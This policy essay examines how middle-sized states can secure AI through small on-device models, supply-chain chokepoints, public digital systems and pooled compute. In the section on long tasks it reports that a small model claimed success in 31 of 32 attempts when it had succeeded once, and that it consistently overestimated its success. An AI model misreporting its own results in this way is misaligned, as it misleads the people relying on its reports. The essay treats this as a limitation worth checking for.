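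Training a small model for one job can work even better. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) compares small and frontier models at finding relationships in text, such as which person works for which company. Small models trained for the task rivalled frontier models that had no extra training. One with 360 million parameters took about 0.12 seconds per item on an ordinary desktop processor. The comparison favours the small models, since a frontier model might also improve with training. But a hospital that wants to sort records by diagnosis only needs a model that sorts them accurately enough, and running it locally avoids sending the records to another company.

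*Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are already good enough for most of what a personal assistant does, including scheduling, summarising and using other software, but that they remain well behind large models in open-ended scientific reasoning, programming from vague instructions and tasks that need a lot of knowledge about the world. The gap in knowledge may be the hardest to close because a small model has fewer parameters in which to store facts, though a device could look some facts up in a local database.

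### Long tasks

Small models do much worse when they have to complete a long task by themselves. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) studies AI agents that work through a computer's command line, for example to configure a system or repair software. On a standard set of 89 such tasks, the best frontier systems succeed 87.4 percent of the time, while the strongest models with fewer than 10 billion parameters succeed 28.8 percent of the time.

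One possible remedy is to let the small model try many times. The table shows the results when Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B made 32 attempts at each task and either it or GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model with open weights, chose the best one.

| Method | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, one attempt | 21.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, and it chooses | 35.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, and GLM-5.2 chooses | 44.0% |
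| Qwen3.5-9B, 32 attempts, with a perfect choice | 56.2% |
| GLM-5.2, one attempt | 62.3% |

With 32 times as much work, the small model still solved far fewer tasks than the large one did on its first attempt. It often found a correct solution but failed to identify it. On one task, it succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts but judged that it had succeeded in 31. Before starting, it also overestimated its success rate by 41 percentage points on average, compared with 15 for GLM-5.2. Small models are therefore more useful when something else can check the result, such as an automatic test of a computer program.

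Agents also strain the device. At 25 tokens a second, generating the 20,000 tokens a day assumed earlier for light use would take about 13 minutes. The million tokens assumed for agents would take 11 hours, or two weeks for 32 attempts. Real times would be shorter because a device reads text faster than it writes it, but a phone's battery would not last. Long tasks also fill the memory. On the laptops in the Hugging Face article, generation slows by 30 to 50 percent once the text exceeds about 10,000 tokens.

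The usual reply is to divide the work between small and large models. Many of an agent's steps are routine, such as putting a request into the format another program expects. Belcak and colleagues, cited in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a new chip for running language models, estimated that small models could handle 40 to 70 percent of the calls that three open agent systems make to large ones. They also estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters is 10 to 30 times cheaper to run than one with 70 to 175 billion.

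If half the calls moved to a model that cost a twentieth as much, the total cost would fall by nearly half:

0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 20 = 0.525

That is a large saving, but almost all of the remaining cost would come from the large model. The system would also have to identify which steps were too hard for the small model, which is unreliable at this because it is overconfident. Dividing the work this way reduces the need for data centres but does not remove it.

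A government could also use an open large model instead of a foreign company's closed one. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. These models need data-centre chips, but a government could run them on a small cluster of its own and send them only the work that local devices can't manage. Relying on open models may become harder as agents move into law, accounting and healthcare. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, these models will probably struggle to keep up in such fields, where tasks take more expertise and often involve specialised software, though the evidence so far is very limited.

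Sending routine work to local devices would still free data-centre capacity for difficult tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens seems to be growing much faster than supply. If so, local devices would help most when rented compute is scarce and expensive.

### Who makes the models and the chips?

A country that relies on small models may still depend on the companies that build large ones, because developers often make small models by distillation, which means training them on a larger model's outputs. In Epoch AI's data, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 percent on graduate-level science questions. A version that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of R1, its much larger reasoning model, scored 62 percent. If American developers managed to block distillation and Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, new small models would probably improve more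 slowly. Existing copies would keep working but gradually fall behind.

Middle-sized states have some protection against this, because small models are fairly cheap to train. By the formula used earlier for Meituan's LongCat, training a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes:

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10^23 operations

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s would finish the initial training run in about three weeks. The developer would also need time for experiments and later training, but the whole project would fit on a cluster like Britain's Isambard-AI. Companies outside the United States and China already make good small models. In Epoch AI's comparison of models that run on consumer hardware, EXAONE 4.0, from South Korea's LG, scored highest on the science questions, at 74 percent. The comparison also includes models from France's Mistral and the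 UAE's Technology Innovation Institute.

Most of the chips in local devices are imported too. Nvidia, AMD, Apple and Qualcomm are all American, and TSMC manufactures many of their best processors in Taiwan. Export controls can apply to consumer products as well as data-centre chips, which is why Nvidia sells a weaker version of the RTX 5090 in China. A country that runs models on local devices therefore still depends on AI's concentrated supply chain.

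But it changes what a foreign government can do with that dependence. A ban on new chips would leave millions of phones and laptops working, and better models could keep making them more useful, as happened between 2024 and 2026. Buyers also have more suppliers to choose from, since Samsung in South Korea, MediaTek in Taiwan and Huawei in China all design phone processors. A government that tried to cut off another country's supply of phones and laptops would hurt its own companies' sales and anger consumers, so it would probably do so only in a serious conflict.

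### Cyber defence may need the best model

A year-old model can still translate a letter as well as it did when it was released, but its usefulness in computer security depends partly on which models attackers have. If an attacker's model can find a flaw that the defender's model misses, the defender may learn about the flaw only after the attack.

In the American government's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro solved fewer than half as many cybersecurity challenges as GPT-5.5. V4 Pro was among the best open-weight models at the time and is too large to run on a laptop, so models small enough to do so would probably have done worse.

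Governments have reason to worry about this. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) describes middle-sized states as anxious about their cybersecurity after recent leaps in AI. Less than two weeks before the June cut-off, Anthropic had announced that governments and institutions in 15 partner countries would get access to Mythos, its most advanced model.

Local models can still do a lot for cyber defence. They can read logs, flag suspicious messages and check whether computers have the latest updates, even on networks that security officials don't want to connect to the internet. Many attacks also exploit known flaws that organisations haven't yet fixed, so slow maintenance can be as dangerous as a weak model. When a software company uses a frontier model to find and fix a flaw, all its customers can install the update.

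This doesn't cover software that a country writes for itself, such as a tax system or the controls of a power station. Someone with a strong model needs to search that software for vulnerabilities before an attacker does. A few hundred specialists could do the work, so the government would need reliable frontier access only for them. Edge deployment reduces the number of people who depend on foreign models, but it cannot protect these specialists from losing access.

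### Military devices without a connection

Some military equipment has to run AI on the device. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and radio signals can reveal the position of whoever sends them. Even a working link causes delay, and a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in half a second. A drone that can recognise and follow its target with an onboard chip can continue after it loses contact. RUSI's commentary also mentions that some military uses may need models that respond milliseconds faster than an enemy's, which favours a simple model beside the sensor over a better one far away.

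A network that detects vehicles in video may have only 10 to 50 million parameters. At 8 bits per parameter, it needs at most 50 megabytes of memory, an eightieth of what an 8-billion-parameter language model needs at 4 bits. A middle-sized state could train such a network on a handful of chips, but would probably have more trouble collecting enough labelled video from the right sensors, in the right terrain and weather.

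Headquarters need more compute than a drone but much less than a national data centre. The American Maven system processed 20 billion tokens on its busiest day in the Iran campaign, a fiftieth of the daily total in the earlier estimate for light use by 50 million people. Processing them with a model of the same size would take about a fiftieth of the chips, or some 150 H100s. The servers would draw about 200 kilowatts before cooling, so they could fit in a protected building. This estimate is rough because Maven includes Anthropic's Claude, whose size is secret, and because busy hours would need more chips than the daily average.

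Working without a connection also removes a safeguard. An office assistant can pass a difficult case to a larger model or a person, but a drone out of contact has to act on its own model's output or abandon the task. This is risky if the model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. In one of the command-line tasks, Qwen3.5-9B put its chance of success at 88 percent and then failed all 32 times, though those tests didn't measure how well a model recognises targets.

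An enemy who captures a drone may be able to copy its model and learn how to deceive it. Armed forces therefore need to test these systems in realistic conditions, including jamming and deception, and update them often. RUSI's commentary recommends that Britain and Canada build shared testing sites for military AI and use the results when deciding what to buy. For unconnected weapons, such sites are a more useful investment than a large data centre, although developers still need some central compute to train each new version.

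### In which futures is edge deployment enough?

How well edge deployment works will depend on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, describes four possible futures for middle-sized states. The futures differ in how fast frontier AI improves and in the size of the "frontier premium", the advantage of the best systems over open-weight or other cheap alternatives.

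| | Small frontier premium | Large frontier premium |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

Edge deployment works best in Adopt for Advantage, where cheap models are nearly as good as the best ones and devices stay useful for years because frontier models improve slowly. A country gains most by training its workers and adapting its businesses, much as the Economic Survey and the RUSI commentary recommend. It would still need a modest cluster for training models and for work that doesn't fit on a device.

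Transform or Die describes a scenario in which open-weight models remain close to the frontier but everything changes quickly. Local devices could handle much of the routine work, but they may not be enough for a competitive economy. The frontier premium compares the best models with open models of any size, including those with a trillion parameters, which are too large to run on a phone. If companies abroad replace whole departments with agents, a country that has only small local models could fall behind even though better models are free to download, because it would need data centres to run them.

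Tiered Access leaves a lasting gap between the best models and the alternatives. Local models would be enough for schools, clinics and most offices, which mainly need reliable results at a low price, but not for cyber defence, advanced science or industries whose foreign competitors had better models. Slow progress would at least give a government time to negotiate access to the best models for those users.

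Chokepoint World is the worst case for running models on local devices. In this scenario, Winter-Levy and colleagues imagine that large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, while developers learn to prevent distillation and keep their methods secret. The United States would then have the ability and a reason to restrict access to the best systems, especially those with cyber and military abilities. Small models could keep basic services and some weapons working if access were cut off, but they could not match the leading systems' economic or defence benefits.

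The two variables affect each other. Winter-Levy and colleagues point out that if progress depends on ever more compute, it may both be fast and favour the leading country. A lag also matters more when progress is fast, because a model that is a year behind may then lack whole abilities instead of being only slightly worse.

Late 2026 looks closest to the fast half of the table, and the frontier premium seems to be growing. That could change, since open models nearly caught up in early 2025 before the gap widened again. A government could track the gap without relying on published rankings by testing the best local model and the best hosted one every few months on the same unpublished tasks from its own hospitals, tax offices and security agencies. It could then buy data-centre compute for the work where the difference matters.

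## Which foundational layers give a smaller state leverage?

A country that runs small models on local devices still imports its chips and, usually, its models. Investing in AI's foundational layers might make that dependence less risky, but "foundational layers" refers to two different things.

Some people use "foundational layers" to mean the inputs to compute: lithography machines, memory, packaging, materials, minerals and energy. A state that controls a scarce input may be able to bargain for chips or access to models. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, describes control of such inputs as an emerging "dominant strategy" among middle-sized states that want sovereign AI. Other people use the term to mean public assets, such as data, language resources, digital identity, payment systems, skills and technical standards. These rarely give a government anything to withhold from another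 country, but they help its people get more use out of any model, foreign or domestic.

### How trade becomes a weapon

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, explain why some countries can use trade to coerce others. They argue that global networks tend to concentrate power, whereas earlier scholars had often expected mutual dependence to spread it. A new user usually joins through the best-connected members, or hubs, because a service that everyone uses is worth more and costs less to run. As the hubs grow, they become hard to leave unless many other users leave at the same time.

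The main example is SWIFT, a company near Brussels that carries payment messages between banks. About 500 firms in 22 countries used it in 1977. By 2016, it served some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries.

A government with authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and can cut others off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. It needs both legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic laws and agencies that let it use that position. The United States, for instance, could collect information from the internet companies on its territory but had no institutions for cutting other countries off the internet.

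Hosting a hub does not always give a smaller state leverage. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but Belgium could not have decided alone to disconnect Iranian banks in 2012. SWIFT did so under EU rules, after heavy American pressure. Farrell and Newman thought that only the United States, the EU and increasingly China could make full use of such networks, though other states might still disrupt them.

Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, adds three tests for a true chokepoint. One country, or a group of close allies, must dominate the market, typically with a share near 90 percent. Buyers must have no substitute in the short term. And the country must be able to do far more harm to its target than to itself.

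Medical masks failed the substitution test. The United States bought about three-quarters of its masks from China in early 2020 and ran short when China curbed exports, but American factories quadrupled their N95 output within a year. Rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics, pass all three tests. China refines roughly 90 percent of them, and a new mine typically takes nine years to start production. China earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites an estimate that losing 30 percent of its supply of a single rare earth, neodymium, would cost the United States more than $600 billion. That loss would be over 170 times the revenue China would give up by ending all of those exports.

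Together, these accounts give four conditions for leverage: buyers have few substitutes, new suppliers take years to appear, the government controls the supply, and the country can withstand the consequences of withholding it. The table gives a rough judgement of four cases.

| Input | Few substitutes? | Slow to replace? | Government control? | Bearable cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Shared with Washington | Doubtful |
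| High-bandwidth memory, South Korea | Mostly | Yes | Shared with Washington | Doubtful |
| Chip materials, Japan | For some materials | Varies by material | Largely | Often |
| Oil and electricity, Canada | Only in some regions | Often | Split with the provinces | No |

### ASML and the Netherlands

ASML has the clearest monopoly in the AI supply chain. In June 2026, it became the first European company to be worth more than $700 billion, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why ASML's Semiconductor Monopoly Doesn't Give Europe Strategic Control*.

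The Dutch government can refuse export licences for ASML's machines, but it has not used this power independently. It licensed the sale of an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, then let the licence lapse in 2019 under American pressure. The United States had strong leverage because the machines contain American parts, including light sources from ASML's subsidiary in San Diego.

Those parts would also make it very hard to use ASML against the United States. If the Netherlands withheld machines, Washington could withhold light sources, and ASML would soon have trouble building machines for anyone. An embargo meant to pressure Washington would first hurt Taiwan and South Korea, because TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix buy many of the machines. It would also work slowly, since chip plants would keep the machines they already have, although a lack of spare parts and maintenance would hurt them sooner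 than a halt in deliveries.

A small state must also expect retaliation. In the autumn of 2025, the Dutch government took control of key decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes in China, European carmakers began to run short, and the Dutch government suspended its order within two months. The episode suggests that Dutch leverage is limited, especially since the chips China withheld were simple and cheap.

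ASML still gives the Netherlands some leverage. Washington sought Dutch agreement before the two countries widened their controls on older lithography machines in 2023, which suggests that the Netherlands had something it needed. But a role in negotiations over how to restrict China is worth less than a guarantee of AI chips or models, and there is little sign that the Netherlands has used its position to get one.

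### South Korean memory

South Korea's position in high-bandwidth memory is nearly as strong. The market shares that Akimitsu collected imply that SK Hynix and Samsung sold almost 80 percent of it in 2025. Micron, an American company, sold the rest. If the Korean companies stopped selling, the world would have only a little over 40 percent of its previous supply even if Micron doubled its output. China's experience suggests that new suppliers take years to appear, since its largest memory maker has only begun mass production.

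South Korea seems unlikely to use this power against the United States. Chips are its largest export, American troops help defend it, and it wants to buy Nvidia's processors in large numbers. Nvidia can't build those processors without Korean memory, so an embargo would also stop South Korea's own deliveries. South Korea no longer decides whether to withhold this kind of memory from China, because Washington has extended its own export controls to it. Both Korean companies also have large plants in China, which exposes them to pressure from Beijing.

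Asking for earlier delivery of AI chips when negotiating memory contracts looks more realistic for South Korean companies than threatening to stop supplies. Nvidia's promise of more than 260,000 chips may be partly due to this mutual dependence, though that is a guess.

### What happened when Japan used its materials

Japan tried to use such leverage in July 2019. During a dispute over compensation for wartime forced labour, it tightened export licensing for three chemicals that South Korean companies needed to make chips and screens. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, uses the case as a warning because South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers.

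The results differed between chemicals. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, an acid for etching and cleaning chips, fell by more than four-fifths between 2018 and 2022, but it continued to buy most of its imported photoresists, the light-sensitive coatings used to print circuits, from Japan. Japan lost part of a market and gained little from the restrictions, which it removed in 2023 after a new South Korean government had sought better relations.

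Materials can still give a smaller state leverage if they are hard enough to copy. The Japanese company Ajinomoto makes nearly all of the insulating film in high-end chip packages. Japan earns little from such products compared with the value of the chips that need them, so it would lose little at first by withholding one. The hydrogen fluoride case suggests that it could lose much more later as customers leave.

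### Energy exporters

Chatham House suggests that energy could give middle-sized states more leverage than any other ingredient of AI, because energy supply may be the main limit on AI development by 2030, even in the United States. It points to cheap fuel in the Gulf and the cool climates of Canada, Sweden and Finland.

Energy doesn't fit the theory of chokepoints very well. Farrell and Newman exclude from it commodities that have many suppliers and need no shared network, and a hyperscaler that can't get power in one country can often build in another. An energy-rich state can offer power soon, which is valuable while other countries' grids are full. That helps it attract a data centre but gives it little leverage over the owner's other sites.

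Canada is a better test than most because pipelines and power lines tie its exports to the United States, which buys more than three-quarters of them. American refineries and power grids, in turn, depend on Canadian supplies. Fishman cites an estimate that a 25 percent tariff on Canada would cost Americans about $700 per household. The Trump administration exempted most Canadian goods from its 25 percent tariff, and by December 2025 the effective rate was 3.1 percent.

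Canada benefited there without cutting anything off. In March 2025 the province of Ontario tried a more direct approach and put a 25 percent surcharge on electricity for three American states. President Trump threatened to double the planned tariffs on Canadian steel and aluminium, and Ontario suspended the surcharge a day after it took effect. Ontario also acted on its own authority, which shows how hard it can be for a federal state to control its supposed leverage.

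Gulf exporters face a different problem, because a neighbour can block their route to market. About 20 percent of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas normally passes through the Strait of Hormuz. Iran closed it in the opening days of the 2026 war by striking a small number of ships with fairly cheap drones and missiles. Tankers carrying Iranian oil kept sailing while others stayed away, according to Fishman. Bloomberg's *How Middle Powers Balance the US-China Shock Waves* (2026) described the closure as still in force in early May. Iran forced a much stronger opponent to change its war aims.

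### Use it or keep it in reserve?

Every use of a chokepoint gives buyers a reason to find a way around it, and Fishman points out that this includes countries that haven't been targeted yet. After the United States imposed financial sanctions on Russia in 2014, China built its own payment system, which now has about 1,700 participating institutions in more than 120 countries. It is far smaller than SWIFT, but China could expand it in a crisis. ORF Middle East's *ASML Bottleneck* similarly advises Japan, South Korea, the UAE and India not to rely on a single controlled supply chain for chips. Even friendly customers may therefore look for alternatives to ASML.

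A threat that a state never carries out avoids much of this damage. Fishman distinguishes between weakening a rival by cutting it off now and deterring it by letting it stay dependent and keeping the cut-off in reserve. A middle-sized state with one strong product has little hope of weakening the United States or China, so deterrence suits it better. It could warn that it would slow deliveries or maintenance if a larger country cut off its access to chips or models.

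But the threat has to be believable. Sandbu (2026), in *It is time for Europe to weaponise its chokepoints*, says European leaders have yet to show they are willing to use the instruments they have. guywj, in *The Limits of Leverage*, doubts that a state can use a chokepoint just because it has one, especially a state with "one or two cards to play". Forcing a successful company to serve foreign policy might also discourage people from founding the next one in that country.

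The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* treats resilience and leverage as competing priorities for middle-sized states. A government can spend money on reducing its own dependence or on making other countries depend on it, but the same project rarely does both. A stockpile of chips would keep hospitals running through an embargo but would not deter one. A world-leading materials company might be a deterrent, but it could not run the hospitals' software.

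American export law limits all these strategies because it covers many foreign products made with American technology. Washington can use an ally's chokepoint against China whether or not the ally gets anything in return. It still needs some cooperation, because allied governments issue their own licences and police their own borders. This gives them room to bargain over the details, but much less room to side against Washington.

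### What countries have and what their strategies mention

Few countries have anything like ASML. Europe as a whole appears to have more chokepoints, and Institut Delors' *Relearning the Language of Power* (2026) argues that it could use them to deter both the United States and China. Real Instituto Elcano's *Relearning the language of power*, an analysis based on that report, counts 41 products for which China gets more than 80 percent of its supply from Europe, and 67 for the United States. Most have little to do with AI, such as insulin, medical equipment and machines for making paper, though EUV lithography is also included. A share of 80 percent also doesn't show how quickly a buyer could find another source, and no single European government controls all of these products.

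In the Bennett School's study of the AI supply chain, Liu and Turobov look for less obvious positions of leverage. They group 137 elements, such as helium and chip design, into 14 layers, such as equipment, data and talent. They compare what 47 countries and territories supply with the elements that governments mention in 117 policy and regulatory documents.

The United States and China have positions in most or all layers. Many countries in South America, Africa, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and eastern Europe have positions in only one or two. Most European countries have several positions in a few layers. Japan has a few positions in each of many layers.

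Government attention is much narrower than the supply chain. About a third of all the references in the documents concern just four elements, or 3 percent of the list:

- public subsidies and state investment
- standards and the bodies that set them
- rules on where data is stored and who governs it
- national and specialised datasets

Another third of the elements, about 46, get no mention. Liu and Turobov find that policies focus on familiar elements such as language models and investment, and tend to omit the materials, design services, packaging and networking hardware that make them possible. The elements governments mention most are therefore mainly money and public assets, although bargaining power is more likely to come from inputs.

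A government's documents can also mention things the country doesn't have. India's documents mention eight elements of the talent layer, but India doesn't necessarily have a recorded position in all eight. Liu and Turobov separate policies that fund, restrict or require something from those that only state a goal, which helps to show how serious a government is.

The count is a limited guide to leverage. A country gets one position for an element whether it has one supplier or twenty, and a position in helium counts the same as one in lithography. A government that finds an overlooked position still has to check whether buyers could replace it. But the count can reveal unexpected dependence, as Liu's example of silicon shows. China is the largest producer of raw silicon, yet Germany and South Korea purified about 69 percent of the silicon it used. That share is too low for a chokepoint under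 Fishman's test, and the two governments would have to act together.

A smaller state can benefit economically from its place in the chip supply chain without gaining leverage. Vietnam wants to raise its share of the world's chip assembly, packaging and testing from 1 percent to 8 percent in ten years. At 8 percent, buyers could still go elsewhere, but Vietnam would have more jobs, more skilled workers and a better chance of moving into more technically demanding work.

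### Leicht's bottlenecks

Leicht proposes a strategy for countries that have no monopoly. As AI makes intelligence cheaper, he argues, other constraints will matter more. A model may design a new vaccine or machine, but someone still has to make it. A middle-sized state should find a sector that is not itself AI, that limits what people can do with AI, and that would matter in a contest between the United States and China. He suggests several candidates:

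- the compute supply chain, where the Netherlands and Taiwan are strong
- unusual industrial or strategic data, where he names Israel and Singapore
- robotics, where he names South Korea and Japan
- manufacturing capacity, especially in Germany and Japan

The government would then automate and digitise the chosen sector within months or a few years, buy AI for it, and keep only enough compute at home for crucial services. In negotiations, it would offer the sector's output in return for chips, access to models and protection from AI-enabled attacks. Leicht wants governments to do this early because he expects the terms to get worse as AI becomes more important.

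To explain why Washington would agree, he treats AI as a multiplier on industrial output. If AI doubled what a given amount of industry can produce, and an ally had 30 percent as much industrial capacity as the United States, the two countries together would produce 2 × 1.3 = 2.6 times the original American output. To reach that level alone, the United States would need AI that raised output 2.6-fold. An ally with factories can therefore make up for a considerable lead in AI, as long as the multiplier stays modest.

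This plan relies more on being useful than on making threats, so it avoids some of the problems with chokepoints. It also leaves the country with a more productive industry if AI falls short of expectations, and politicians can promote it as support for existing companies and workers.

Leicht answers the worry that AI will also boost American factories by appealing to comparative advantage, the principle that countries gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. But this principle only implies that Germany will still have something to sell, not that the United States will offer frontier models in return, especially when American tariffs are meant to bring factories home. A country that already sells machines to American companies at market prices would also have to explain why Washington should now give it something extra. Leicht's proposal is most convincing for sectors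 in which American companies can't expand quickly, such as memory or precision equipment, but those sectors also come close to meeting the conditions for a chokepoint.

### India's identity and payment systems

Many more countries can build public digital systems. Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider who owns their* (2025) argues that Europe will probably remain dependent on American cloud services and foreign chips, but that India and Brazil have built their own digital identity, data and payment systems for a fraction of what richer countries spent.

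India's best-known systems are Aadhaar, a digital identity that more than 1.3 billion people have, and the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which lets people send money between banks and payment apps. UPI handled about 20 billion payments a month in late 2025. According to World Bank surveys, the share of Indian adults with a financial account rose from 35 percent in 2011 to 78 percent in 2021. A government campaign to open bank accounts also contributed to this rise. About a third of account holders in 2021 had not used their accounts in the past year.

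These results concern banking and don't show that the systems have made AI more useful, though a connection is plausible. An AI assistant that helps a farmer claim a subsidy has to confirm who the farmer is, find the right records and arrange the payment. If public systems do those jobs through standard interfaces, a developer can build the assistant with an Indian, American or Chinese model and replace the model later.

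Mistakes in a shared system affect every service built on it. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar ran a randomised trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand, where the government had begun requiring Aadhaar checks for food rations. The requirement cut benefits by about 10 percent for people who had not previously registered an ID. An AI service that uses the same checks would turn away some of the same people.

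Language technology in India offers more direct evidence. AI4Bharat, a research group at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, assembled a public dataset of about 230 million pairs of translated sentences and used it to train IndicTrans2, an open translation model for all 22 of India's officially listed languages. Released in 2023, the model outperformed earlier ones on several tests. Its roughly one billion parameters would take up about half a gigabyte at 4 bits each, small enough for a cheap phone. The model serves people whom large developers had often neglected, and it needs no data centre to run.

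### A Basque language model

Basque has fewer than a million speakers, so commercial developers have little reason to collect text in it. Researchers at the University of the Basque Country gathered 4.3 million documents, containing 4.2 billion tokens, and used them to continue training Meta's open-weight Llama 2. In 2024 they released the resulting models, called Latxa, which have up to 70 billion parameters.

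By the usual formula, one pass through the data takes about:

6 × 70 billion × 4.2 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10^21 operations

At 40 percent of their peak speed, 64 H100s could do this in about 19 hours. A university could afford even several passes, because Meta had already paid for the expensive part.

The researchers also built tests from Basque language exams, reading exercises, trivia and public-service exams. Latxa beat all the earlier open models they compared it with by a wide margin. It was competitive with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo in language proficiency, but worse at reading comprehension and questions that required a lot of knowledge. Training on more Basque text had improved the model's Basque without making it as capable in general as GPT-4 Turbo.

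GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and later commercial models may well have overtaken Latxa in Basque too. The Basque text and tests have stayed useful for longer. The same group later used its Basque data with Llama 3.1, and a government could use such tests to choose between foreign models before buying one. This lasting usefulness is a better reason to invest in language resources than the hope of owning the best national model, which may be out of date within a year.

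### When data can be a bargaining chip

Most public data gives a state little leverage, because others can copy it or find something similar. Ukraine's battlefield data is an exception, because no country at peace can produce an equivalent and armed forces want systems trained on real combat. According to AllMind AI's *Ukraine’s AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand*, Ukraine is offering companies and allied countries millions of drone videos and other battlefield records for training AI, while retaining control of the underlying footage.

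Ukraine's control over its footage matters because a developer with its own copy would have less reason to deal with Ukraine again. Ukraine can't take back what a trained model has already learned, but weapons and tactics change quickly, so new recordings remain valuable. A health service might bargain similarly over long, detailed patient records if it protected patients' privacy and had their trust. In both cases, the state would have to sell access repeatedly instead of handing over the data once.

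Skilled people are harder to keep than data. Britain trained many of the researchers behind DeepMind, which Google bought for around $500 million in 2014, and Chatham House says the sale led to a steady flow of AI specialists to the United States. Training people to use AI may be a safer investment than training only the elite who build it, since nurses and tax officials are less likely to move abroad. Chatham House cites the need for such training in Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people and a large digital economy, but where gaps in skills and literacy limit how much people can use AI.

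A government can use standards to gain some power as a customer. If it requires suppliers to use open formats and public interfaces, it can move its records and services to another company, and suppliers have more reason to offer good terms when they know a customer can leave. Governments with larger markets have more of this power, and Sandbu counts the ability to deny access to a big consumer or financial market as a separate form of leverage.

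Even systems built for domestic use can draw foreign pressure. Brazil's central bank runs Pix, a free instant payment service that competes with American card companies. In July 2025, the United States opened a trade investigation into Brazil that covered electronic payment services. Brazil could keep Pix running without any foreign company's permission, but it had to weigh the cost of American tariffs on its exports.

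## Can smaller states pool compute or bargain together?

A state that can't afford enough compute and has no scarce input to bargain with could still share costs or negotiate jointly with other countries. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) compares this approach with three other ways for a middle-sized state to gain more control over AI.

| Approach | What the government has to do | Main risk | Examples |
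|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Invest in one or two parts of the AI supply chain and block foreign takeovers of key companies | It backs the wrong technology | Netherlands, Taiwan |
| Align | Commit to the United States or China and get its promises of access in writing | The great power changes its mind | UAE |
| Share | Pay into joint projects and accept common rules | Partners quarrel or move slowly | EU |
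| Hedge | Buy from several countries, insist on compatible systems and keep other suppliers ready | It pays more and every great power distrusts it | Japan, Singapore |

A government can combine these approaches, as France does by supporting its own AI company, Mistral, and taking part in EU projects. A state that runs open-weight models from several countries on local devices is mostly hedging. Chatham House also suggests that an aligned state could develop small, efficient models with a company such as Google DeepMind or DeepSeek. This might improve the models, but the state would give up some of the independence that makes local models attractive.

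### A shared frontier developer

The most ambitious way to share is to set up a joint organisation that trains frontier models. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, published on the OECD's AI policy site, argues for one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan in more detail.

The economic argument for pooling compute is that partners can split the cost of training a model, which is the same whether one country uses it or twenty. Inference costs grow with the number of users, so each country can pay for its own inference and keep sensitive data at home.

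The members would bring four kinds of resources:

- Researchers: of the 100 most-cited in machine learning, 87 come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China.
- Chips: Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has about 24,000, and the EU's planned gigafactories would add many more.
- Money: by late 2025, the EU had announced more than €20 billion for AI computing.
- Data: members could combine specialised records and split the cost of having experts label them.

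OpenAI alone has far more money and chips. It has announced spending of more than $100 billion a year on Stargate, its data-centre programme. At that rate, €20 billion would last less than three months. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 70 times as much compute as Jupiter has. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together seem to have less computing power than one Amazon site in Indiana.

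The figure for researchers also overstates how many a joint developer could readily hire, because it includes people who grew up in countries such as France or India and now work for American companies. The developer would have to persuade many of them to move.

Abecassis and colleagues project that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, and the cluster for it $20.6 billion. Final training is only a small part of a developer's research and development compute: 9.6 percent at OpenAI and 22.6 percent at MiniMax. If a joint developer released one leading model in 2028 and its share fell between those two, it would spend $29 billion to $69 billion on compute that year:

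$6.6 billion ÷ 0.226 ≈ $29 billion

$6.6 billion ÷ 0.096 ≈ $69 billion

Ten equal partners would each pay $3 billion to $7 billion. For comparison, Canada's current compute programme is worth C$2 billion over five years.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that good ideas can replace some of this spending, and they point to DeepSeek and Mistral. But DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models in US government tests. If a joint developer accepted a similar lag, its members would be paying for a model close to those they can already download for free.

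Abecassis and colleagues argue more convincingly that new open-weight models might stop being free to download. As these models become more dangerous, security agencies in the United States and China may prevent their release. A joint developer would then be valuable even if its models were a year behind. Building one as insurance could cost much less than racing to the frontier. But it would not protect members against losing access to American chips, because Abecassis and colleagues assume that members can keep buying them.

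### A coalition with the United States

Phillips-Robins and colleagues think middle-sized states would do better working with the United States than without it. They propose a loose network of democracies to share the work of siting, powering and financing data centres. According to their financial model, the United States builds quickly now, but they expect power shortages and local opposition to slow it down. Canada could contribute hydroelectric power, northern Europe its cool climate, and Australia its sunshine. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main one, could help pay.

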